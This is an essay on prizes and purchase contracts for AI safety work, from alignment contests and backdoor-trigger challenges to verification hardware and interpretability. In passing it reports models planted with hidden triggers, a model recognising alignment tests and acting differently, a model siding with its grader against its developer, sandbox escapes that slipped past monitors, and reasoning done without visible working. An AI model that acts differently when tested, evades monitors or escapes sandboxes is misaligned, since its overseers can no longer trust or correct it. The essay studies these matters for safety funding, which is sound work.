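In late 2022 the AI Alignment Awards invited entries on two topics, corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. They required no experience of AI safety and asked readers to tell students about the contest. Of 118 entries, seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five more won $1,000 each.

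The third sponsor, the new Corrigibility Research Fund, promised at least $200,000 in 2026, about half as retroactive prizes and half as ordinary grants (*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, 2026). The fund's manager, Max Harms, gave out $27,000 to six researchers in July and another $48,000 in September. He counts about two dozen winners in all, on roughly a dozen teams (Harms, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026).

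Harms chose the winners alone, without requiring applications, and says that the awards reflect "only my single perspective". He passed over the best-known thinkers on the subject, including Christiano, because he preferred to spend a small budget on people who were less established. A jury working from published criteria would have found that harder. The fund also rewards critics, and Harms had set money aside for one of his own critics before he announced the first awards.

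The largest award he describes is $14,000 to Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the problem that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them, which gives a partly trained AI system a reason to resist further training. The paper gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The system learns to predict the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal at no cost, then acts on that prediction, so actually blocking a change gains it nothing.

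The prize can't have caused Hudson's paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared in October 2025, months before the fund existed. The paper was also accepted at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. So far the awards also offer little to the future researchers they are meant to encourage. The $75,000 comes to about $3,000 for each winner, and somebody who needs $50,000 to take a year off for research can't plan around that. The fund seems to recognise this, since it wrote in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that it expects grants to get projects started and prizes to support them once they have proved their worth.

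Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large. He plans to give out more than $60,000 this December. After eight years of intermittent prizes, he doesn't consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding corrigibility. This is only weak evidence against prizes, because they have offered so little money, but it doesn't support the hope that a modest prize can solve a conceptual problem.

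### Prizes for tests

Contests have done better when they asked for a test instead of a theory. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 asked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so an exception might reveal an undesirable behavior they learned in training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000.

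Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers took two precautions that any sponsor of a safety benchmark could copy. They ran the entries on unreleased models, which Anthropic and DeepMind provided, in case an entrant had picked examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. They also hired people to check the answers, because larger models would almost certainly do worse on a worthless entry such as a true-or-false quiz with the answers swapped.

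The contest received 99 entries in two rounds. McKenzie and colleagues awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prize, because no entry met the criteria for either. One winning task was to repeat a sentence that contained a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones tended to correct it. Another was to judge whether it had been worth taking a bet that was bad on average but had happened to pay off.

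Much of the finding didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell as models grew, then recovered in large enough models. Showing the model one worked example flattened or reversed the decline on all 11. But researchers needed the prize-winning datasets to discover this, and McKenzie and colleagues themselves conclude that trends in small models are a poor guide to large ones. The contest paid $55,000 for tests that led to a correction of its own first result, which seems a good bargain.

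The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences for benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners, who shared $250,000.

Three entries won $50,000 each. Cybench tests AI models on 40 professional-level hacking exercises. AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent with tools such as email will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. BackdoorLLM covers attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model. Another five entries won $20,000 each. Four of them tested whether models could exploit known flaws in websites, resist attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, recognise their own situation, or spot errors in biology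 lab protocols. The fifth tested whether researchers could tell a deceptive model from an honest one by looking only at its internals.

Cybench is the best example of a safety prize going to something people use. The American and British government AI institutes and Anthropic had all tested frontier models with it before the Center for AI Safety announced the winners. The $50,000 therefore can't explain that use, though the prospect of a prize may have encouraged somebody to build the benchmark. Like other tests of its kind, Cybench becomes less useful as models improve, because a developer learns little from running it again once models can solve nearly all of its 40 exercises.

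### A contest with the answer planted

A sponsor can avoid arguments about who has succeeded by planting the answer in advance. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, released three language models that behaved normally until a user gave them a secret trigger, and challenged people to find the trigger. Delaney puts the total prize money at $50,000 and names Dwarkesh Patel as co-organiser.

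zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says the organisers reportedly used 20,000 GPU hours to prepare the models. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $50,000, as much as the prize. Each model had 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* complains about this, although contestants could also question the models and inspect their internal activity over the internet.

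*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, gives the official results. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, which responded to the first 15 digits of pi. Three solved the first of the large models, whose trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

Several contestants found apparent triggers that were not the planted ones. When tushard's hidden instructions to the first model gave the current year as 2025, it wrote a login program that handled passwords insecurely, but it wrote a safer one when the year was 2026. The effect was repeatable and alarming, but unrelated to the planted trigger. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solving all three large models, which the official results contradict.

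Kruger's answer was easy to tell from a correct one because the organisers had planted the correct answer themselves. This would have been harder if a company had asked outside researchers to inspect an ordinary model. However, a method that finds flaws an organiser has put into a model may not find the ones that training has produced by accident. The organisers also didn't fully control what they had planted, since the warm-up trigger often went off at any mention of pi.

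Jane Street also had its own reasons to hold a contest. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, its post about an earlier puzzle, says that anyone who can solve the puzzle has a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. A safety funder might find other companies willing to share the cost of a contest in return for help with recruiting, at least for problems that would make good interview questions.

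### Software that repairs software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025, is the only large contest so far for a beneficial use of AI. Teams had to build a system that could, without human help, find and repair security flaws in free software that volunteers maintain. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on this software, and attackers look for flaws in it.

DARPA planted flaws in widely used programs written in C and Java. A system earned points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, and more for writing a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. Speed and accuracy also counted. A computer could check most of this, which is not possible for alignment proposals.

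DARPA helped finance the teams during the competition. It gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start, before they had built anything. About 40 teams took part in the semi-final in August 2024, and the best seven won $2 million each. The final prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had therefore paid out 71 per cent of the $29.5 million total before the final began.

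Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with about 393 points. Two security companies, Trail of Bits of New York and Theori, came second with 219 and third with 211. The seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

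Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest with technical advice and free use of their models or computers, but none of them entered. Their support cost them little, and the teams demonstrated what the companies' models could do. Google was developing its own bug-finding system, Big Sleep, over the same period, so automated repair would probably have been developed without DARPA, though perhaps not as free software.

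The finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use, and Trail of Bits produced a version that runs on a laptop. A volunteer still has to install the system, pay for the AI model behind it and check the repairs. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got their systems into the software that critical services depend on, so they evidently didn't expect the main prizes to achieve this. The finalists repaired real flaws, which is solid evidence that their systems work. Routine use by the software's maintainers would be better evidence that the contest was worth $29.5 million.

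### Why the top awards went unclaimed

Three of the safety contests advertised a top award that they never paid:

| Contest | Entries | Largest award offered | Largest award paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | $100,000 | $16,000 | under $115,000 |
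| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | nearly 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize each had $250,000 to give away and received about 100 entries. SafeBench gave awards to the best entries without requiring them to meet a fixed standard, and it spent all of its money. The Inverse Scaling Prize set a standard for each level of award and spent 22 per cent. The average award per entry received was about $2,500 for SafeBench and $556 for the Inverse Scaling Prize.

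The stricter rule protected the sponsor from paying $100,000 for a minor result, but it also gives people reason to treat the next $100,000 prize as a $5,000 one. Neither average would pay for a month of a skilled engineer's time, so both contests must have relied on entrants with other reasons to do the work, such as a paper to publish.

The results of these contests depended more on what they asked for than on the size of the prize. The two that asked for benchmarks got datasets that other researchers could use, and DARPA got working software. The alignment contests got essays and proposals, which were useful mainly to people already thinking about the same problem. A larger prize might have produced better proposals, but the judges would still have had no way to tell whether any of them was right.

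### Who entered, and what the developers did

The organisers published the number of entries and the winners' names but no breakdown by occupation, so the share of entrants who were students, academics or independent researchers is unknown. The winners give a partial picture. Universities led four of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest, and companies led the other three. Seventeen people, one of them using a pseudonym, wrote the 11 winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize. Alex Turner, who shared first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, had interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2019).

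Independent entrants were most visible in prizes that took few resources to enter. The first AI Alignment Prize attracted bloggers, an artist and people who had never written about the subject, and none of them needed more than a weekend and a web page to take part. Entrants who have to train a model or build a benchmark need computers and collaborators.

Rethink Priorities reports that people were much more likely to enter the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests when the topic belonged to mainstream research. It suggests waiting for a well-cited paper to define a topic before offering a large prize for it. This would attract more entrants, but it would also steer prizes away from neglected problems like corrigibility, which were the reason for holding some of these contests.

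The think tank also quotes a colleague, Marie Buhl, who argued that a contest achieves little unless a large share of its entrants are new to alignment, since otherwise it only moves existing researchers from one problem to another. She doubted that money would attract the best outsiders, because people with established careers in computer science are already well paid and would give up a great deal by switching. The prizes so far can't show whether money would attract such people, because none offered an individual enough to replace even one year of their salary.

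Frontier developers have mostly played a supporting role in these contests. Anthropic and DeepMind provided models for the Inverse Scaling Prize, Anthropic adopted Cybench, and four companies supported DARPA's contest. At least two prizewinners had ties to frontier developers. Everitt was partly at DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, won $10,000 from ARC and a share of another $5,000. Sums this small can hardly have affected either company's plans. Delaney suggests restricting some alignment prizes to people outside the frontier companies, arguing that cash motivates them more.

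No published result from these contests describes a developer moving staff or computing power to safety work because of a prize. The closest claim comes from the ARC Prize, a visual-puzzle contest meant to make AI more capable. Its organisers reported hearing from several large corporate labs that had started internal projects on the problem (ARC Prize, 2024).

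## Which AI results could be written into a contract

The AI contests produced the most useful results when they asked for something a judge could check, such as a working software repair. A large contract needs more than that. Before promising hundreds of millions of dollars, a funder should be able to answer yes to three questions:

1. Can an outsider check whether a team has met the target?
2. Does passing the check mean that the team has solved the problem?
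3. Will the target still matter when somebody meets it?

Netflix could measure exactly how accurate its prize winner's method was, but it never used the full method. Tests that are easy to score are often also easy to pass without solving the underlying problem, so few AI targets are easy to score, hard to game and useful in practice.

### Proving what AI chips are doing

AI companies use their chips mainly to train new models and to run finished ones (inference). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Each government would need proof that the other's data centres were running models and not training them. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for devices that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

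Very few people work on AI verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton), the head of a Sheffield company in the field estimates that it has about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and has spent less than £15 million so far. The company would gain from more funding, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a modest contract could multiply the effort. The contract's judges would also have to come from the same small group.

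The simplest approach relies on how much data the chips exchange. When many servers train a model together, each one calculates adjustments to the model's weights and sends them to the others. A server that only answers questions sends the others little data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with four chips in total. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second therefore allowed all the inference but made training impractically slow.

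They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange adjustments only occasionally. It cut total traffic by about 99 per cent, but each exchange still caused a burst far above the limit.

The limit might fail for a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. One full set of adjustments to those weights takes up 1.34 terabytes, which would take roughly 10 seconds to calculate and 15 days to send at 1 megabyte a second. If the servers exchanged adjustments only once every 500 steps, training would still run about 270 times slower than normal. But if they could also compress each exchange to a hundredth of its size without harming the model, training would run less than 4 times slower. A contract for a device that enforces a limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore be easy to judge, but the winning device might be nearly useless. The contract should instead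 specify how much the device must slow training and let the engineers choose the method.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is a harder problem because most of its computation is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates the attempts on the 95 per cent of its computing power under inspection and calculates the adjustments to the model on a hidden 5 per cent. The post concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they admit that an operator could easily fake their software's readings.

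Traffic limits are only one possible part of a device. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds random checks. The operator commits in advance to a record of all its work, and inspectors pick items at random and run them again. If a fraction *f* of the items conceal something else and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

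1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one item in 1,000 is false and the inspectors check 5,000, they have a 99.3 per cent chance of catching the operator. They don't need to repeat most of the work, so the checks can stay cheap.

Estimates of how soon such a system could be ready vary. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates one to two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments can't verify rules on data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect operators to find ways round the hardware until it has undergone much more research and hostile testing. Inference-only devices are therefore further from ready than the pneumococcal vaccines were in 2009, but engineers can at least describe what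 they are trying to build.

### A contract for inference-only devices

The terms and figures below are illustrative. The product is a kit that fits an existing rack of 72 AI chips. The example assumes such a rack costs $5 million, including its share of the building's cost.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The kit slows text, image and video work by no more than 5 per cent |
| Training | Every method on a hidden list takes at least 100 times longer than without the kit |
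| Random checks | Inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one item in 1,000 |
| Secrecy | The kit reveals no model weights or customer data to the inspectors |
| Tamper resistance | Two attack teams get ten kits each and 90 days, and neither defeats a kit without setting off an alarm within an hour |
| Field trial | The kit runs on 200 racks in a working data centre for six months |
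| Price cap | Operators pay no more than $10,000 a kit for five years |
| Top-up | The funder adds $20,000 to each of the first 20,000 kits |
| Guaranteed order | The funder itself buys 12,000 of those kits as soon as one design passes |
| Capacity pledge | A maker that promises *X* kits a year, up to 10,000, earns *X*/10,000 of the top-ups and of the guaranteed order; two makers that pass in the same year split them equally |
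| Judge | A panel named in the contract, with no stake in any maker |
| Expiry | A kit must pass every test by 31 December 2029 |

The hidden list of training methods is meant to stop a maker from designing a kit around the published examples. It would include DiLoCo with heavy compression and reinforcement learning in which outside chips calculate the adjustments. It would also include training inside a single rack, which a limit on traffic between racks does not prevent. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists the absence of such training among the claims that a fuller system could prove.

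The kit must also let the operator load a model, which briefly requires far more data than inference does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, so that only approved models can be loaded. This would also hamper the developer with the hidden 5 per cent, who needs to load freshly adjusted weights repeatedly.

To resist tampering, the kit needs its own sealed hardware, since operators control any software on their own machines. The attack teams would earn $2 million for each design they defeat, because testers on a flat fee have little reason to keep looking for flaws. A kit that survives 90 days may still fail later, so the funder would hold back a tenth of each top-up for two years and give it to anyone who broke the kit in that time.

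The panel would need people who know how intelligence agencies attack hardware. In tomsmilton's view, only a government can supply that experience, and the post suggests the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its colleagues in the National Cyber Security Centre. A panel from one country wouldn't persuade a rival, so the contract would name experts from several. The panel could add newly published training methods to the hidden list until a maker submits its kit, but it could not raise the pass marks. Makers would then avoid the kind of mid-contest rule changes that drove entrants out of XPRIZE's food contest.

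In the example, the operator pays 0.2 per cent of the rack's cost, and the maker receives 0.6 per cent. These prices are in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Kokotajlo and Rodriguez, 2026), an interview with the project's head, puts verification hardware at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

To see whether a company would enter, suppose it has to spend $30 million on development, has a 25 per cent chance of passing and can then make each kit for $8,000. If it passes, it also has to build a factory for 10,000 kits a year, which costs another $30 million. The guaranteed order brings in $22,000 a kit above production costs, or $264 million, which leaves $234 million after paying for the factory. A 25 per cent chance of that is worth $58.5 million. If the money arrives three years after the development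 spending and investors want 15 per cent a year, it is worth $38 million at the outset, so the company enters. If a rival has the same chance and might take half, the figure falls to about $34 million, which still just covers the development spending.

The guaranteed order has to be that large because no operator will buy a device that stops it from training models unless a law or treaty requires it to. With a guarantee of only 4,000 kits and no other customers, entering the market would be worth less than $10 million to the company, and it would stay out.

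The funder's largest possible bill is:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed order | 12,000 × $30,000 | $360 million |
| Top-ups on other kits | 8,000 × $20,000 | $160 million |
| Testing up to five designs | 5 × $6 million | $30 million |
| Rewards for attackers | 5 × $2 million | $10 million |
| Total | | $560 million |

If operators later bought all 12,000 of the funder's kits at $10,000 each, the funder would recover $120 million. If no design passed by the end of 2029, it would have spent at most $40 million.

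The funder's main risk is that it buys kits nobody installs. The countries' own payments protected the vaccine donors against this kind of risk, but the guaranteed order removes most of that protection. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a deal like the one it proposes at 5 to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, a funder that paid the full $560 million would spend, on average, $5.6 billion for each deal that had kits ready. This may be reasonable if the deal would fail without proven hardware. Kits might also help to enforce domestic rules. A funder that expects neither benefit should pay for a few working prototypes rather than a large order.

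The expiry date is a compromise. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to take over AI research by the end of 2028, and if he is right, a kit that passed in 2031 might be too late. But a 2028 deadline would exclude any team that needs more than two years.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has a stated property. The results are easy to judge because a program called a proof checker verifies every step, so the funder doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

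But a proof covers only the stated property. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a software library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multi-threaded programs, and a program with no memory errors can still give wrong answers.

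A funder should therefore begin with a property that somebody needs. In the contract above, a useful property would be that the kit's software never lets unapproved weights through. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses formal methods for a similar purpose, combining them with one-way data links in a design that protects AI models from theft by foreign governments. Even a perfect proof about the software would not stop somebody from drilling into the box, so the attack teams would still be necessary.

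Setting the reward is harder than judging the result, because the work needed to write proofs is falling so quickly. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic announced that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs.

The seL4 proof cost $5 million at $250,000 per person-year, so a few years earlier a funder using it as a guide might have offered $5 million for each verified library. For 123 libraries it would owe $615 million, more than the whole bill for the inference-only kits. If AI could verify each library for $50,000, the work would cost only about $6 million. The $50,000 is invented, and seL4 was probably harder to verify than most of the libraries, but a much smaller pricing error would still waste most of the money.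 Anthropic and Theorem also did this work without a prize, so very little of the $615 million would have bought anything extra.

A price that starts low and rises would reduce the danger. The funder could offer $20,000 for each library, increase the offer by 10 per cent a month and pay the current price to whoever delivers a proof first. If the real cost were $50,000, the tenth increase would take the price past it, and the funder would pay about $52,000. A team that waited for more would risk losing the job to a competitor. The method works badly if only one company has a good enough AI system, because that company can wait without this risk. The funder should therefore publish a maximum price.

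### Finding what a model conceals

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the US government support interpretability with prizes, advance market commitments, grants and tax credits. The memo concedes that it may be too early for standard measures of how well a model can be understood. Without such measures, a funder may be tempted to pay for a particular method instead of a result.

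Sparse autoencoders show why that is risky. These small neural networks rewrite the activity inside a larger model as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as a place or an intention to deceive. In 2024 a funder might well have offered $50 million for a sparse autoencoder that captured 95 per cent of the activity in a leading model.

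In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that much simpler tools detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The team decided to give the technique lower priority. Delaney cites its decline as a warning that a prize for one approach may be much less relevant a year later. Sparse autoencoders may still prove useful for some purposes, but even if they don't, a team that had spent two years on the $50 million target would have strong reason to finish, and the funder would be legally bound to pay.

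A contract that pays for finding planted faults avoids this problem, because teams can use any method. A funder could extend Jane Street's contest for finding hidden triggers as follows:

1. Several independent groups prepare 20 models and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to give it a hidden fault.
2. The groups lodge the answers with a judge before any team sees the models.
3. Each team says which models are faulty and describes what sets off each fault.
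4. The judge pays for at least 18 correct verdicts, provided that the descriptions are right too.

A team that guessed at random would get 18 or more verdicts right about once in 5,000 tries. With 100 such teams, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 2 per cent, and none could guess the descriptions. The funder could repeat the contest with each new generation of models, so the target would not go out of date when methods changed.

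Planted faults may still be unlike those that arise by accident. Having several groups plant them helps, since a tool that recognises only one group's method will miss the others' faults. Using models saved partway through real training runs would help more. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 after giving them some extra training. In one scenario, a late version sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. If a team found such differences without being told where they were, that would be better evidence that it could find real faults.

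Developers would have to share those versions, and a cash prize gives them little reason to. A funder could start with old models because their secrets are worth less.

The winners might also find ordinary customers, such as auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028. The law does not require any particular interpretability tool, so auditors would buy one only if it made their work better or cheaper.

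### Why good behaviour is a poor basis for payment

Nobody can yet write a test that would show that the whole alignment problem is solved. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would be paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that it was. The panel's opinion would replace the test, so a team could do excellent work for five years and still lose because two members had doubts. Delaney expects many small improvements along the way and doesn't think one big prize at the end is the best approach.

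A funder might try to avoid the panel by paying a developer whose model behaves well in a long series of tests. This would be easy to score, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

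A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's reviewers used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. They found that it had in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

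Some invented numbers show how much money this could waste. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, the judges will observe misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

of them. If the model suspects a test in only 5 per cent of ordinary use, its real rate is 9.55 per cent. A contract that paid for any rate below 2 per cent would pay for a model that misbehaves almost five times as often as the contract allows. Better recognition of tests would lower the measured rate further without making the model any safer. A developer might reward this during training without meaning to, simply by keeping whichever version scored best.

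Even if a developer never sees the test questions, its model has to read them and may recognise that it is being tested. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an auditing non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed computing environment. According to MINT Research, Google could not see the questions and the auditors could not see the model's weights. This arrangement would suit a prize judge well, because the developer couldn't train the model on the questions. The computing cost less than 5 per cent extra, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. The arrangement still required some trust, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services verified the environment.

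Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way for the judges to tell whether it is pretending. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also decide how to respond to a test without the judges seeing it.

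AI control is a narrower target and looks more promising. Researchers in this field try to prevent a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. Delaney suggests paying for a supervisor built from a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a stated reliability and within a stated computing limit. A judge could measure both the reliability and the computing used.

A supervisor good enough for this year's models may not be good enough for next year's. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught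 nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, reports that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

A control contract could pay half the reward when a supervisor passes and the other half if it still passes a year later, against the newest models available. Teams would have a reason to build supervisors that still work on newer models. They would also demand a larger reward, since nobody knows how capable those models will be.

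### Tutors and computer chips

Beneficial uses of AI are often easier to test, because researchers already know how to measure whether people are healthier or better educated. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), by David Patterson and others, proposes milestones that include an AI tutor for children around the world.

A funder could write a contract that pays for an AI reading tutor's results in a randomised trial. Some schools would get the tutor and others would not, and an independent group would test all the children's reading a year later. If children were assigned individually, the trial would need about 400 in each group to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, a worthwhile improvement for a school programme. Assigning whole schools, as here, would require considerably more children.

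Test scores could rise because children were drilled for the exam, so the judges should keep the questions secret and test the children again a year after the lessons end. Ordinary chatbots are also improving and might teach children just as well by the time of the trial. The schools without the tutor should get the best free chatbot, so that the funder pays only for what the tutor adds. This comparison would keep the contract useful as AI improves, though a company might hesitate to compete against products that don't exist yet.

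The UK government already has a purchase commitment for AI hardware. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that ministers were offering about £100 million to buy British chips for running AI models, provided the chips met set performance standards. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced on 7 December that three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, had received contracts worth £146.8 million in total. Their machines will go into the AI Research Resource, a £750 million programme of computers for researchers, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

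The government calls this an "Advanced Market Commitment" and itself an early customer. But it has chosen three suppliers, so the scheme now looks more like Frontier's delivery contracts than the open offer for pneumococcal vaccine. The government's venture fund has also invested in Fractile and OLIX. The government will therefore have to decide whether to accept machines from companies it partly owns, which is a good reason to have someone else run the performance tests.

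Speed and energy use are easy for an outsider to measure, and the state itself will use the machines, so it has a reason to care whether they work. It is too early to tell from the contracts whether a guaranteed order produces better chips. The contracts also aren't designed to promote safety, although Fractile's founder expects AISI to be among the users. More efficient chips make both safe and unsafe uses of AI cheaper.

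In a later round, the government could ask for safety features in the same machines, such as sealed records of what each chip has done. It would be buying the hardware anyway, so it would pay only the extra cost of those features. tomsmilton also proposes using Britain's national AI computers for verification experiments. Those computers could host the six-month field trial of an inference-only kit.

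## Would the leading AI companies respond to the money?

Start-ups could build most of the products described in the last section, but some safety work depends on the frontier developers. Only they can hand over half-trained models for inspection, or move their own researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. They are unlikely to do either for a sum that is small by their standards.

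Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). It took in another $17 billion in the third quarter (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, 2026). By November its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, more than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly, according to figures from R&D World.

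*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in August. Less is public about its research budget. Its 2025 accounts came out through a journalist rather than a filing, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, of which research was only a part.

### $1.5 billion over ten years

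Suppose a funder offers AI developers $1.5 billion for safety results, the same amount donors pledged for pneumococcal vaccine, and spreads it evenly over ten years, or $150 million a year. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $19.5 billion a year on research and development, so winning all of the money would add 0.8 per cent to that budget.

The offer would also shrink relative to the companies' budgets. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If Anthropic's research budget grew as fast as its computing spending for two more years, $150 million would be 0.05 per cent of it. Growth this fast can't last a decade, but a funder that fixes the total in advance would do better to spend most of it early.

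A fairer comparison is with what the company already spends on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Its computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers and most of the rest on research (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses technology companies. If two-thirds of that was for research and 6 per cent of the research was on safety, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year on computing for safety work.

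On these figures, the prize fund would equal roughly a tenth of what one company already spends on computing for safety. The true ratio could be quite different, because the 6 per cent covers a single week and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. A funder could then see whether safety's share of computing rose after it announced a prize, which no prize sponsor in AI has been able to do.

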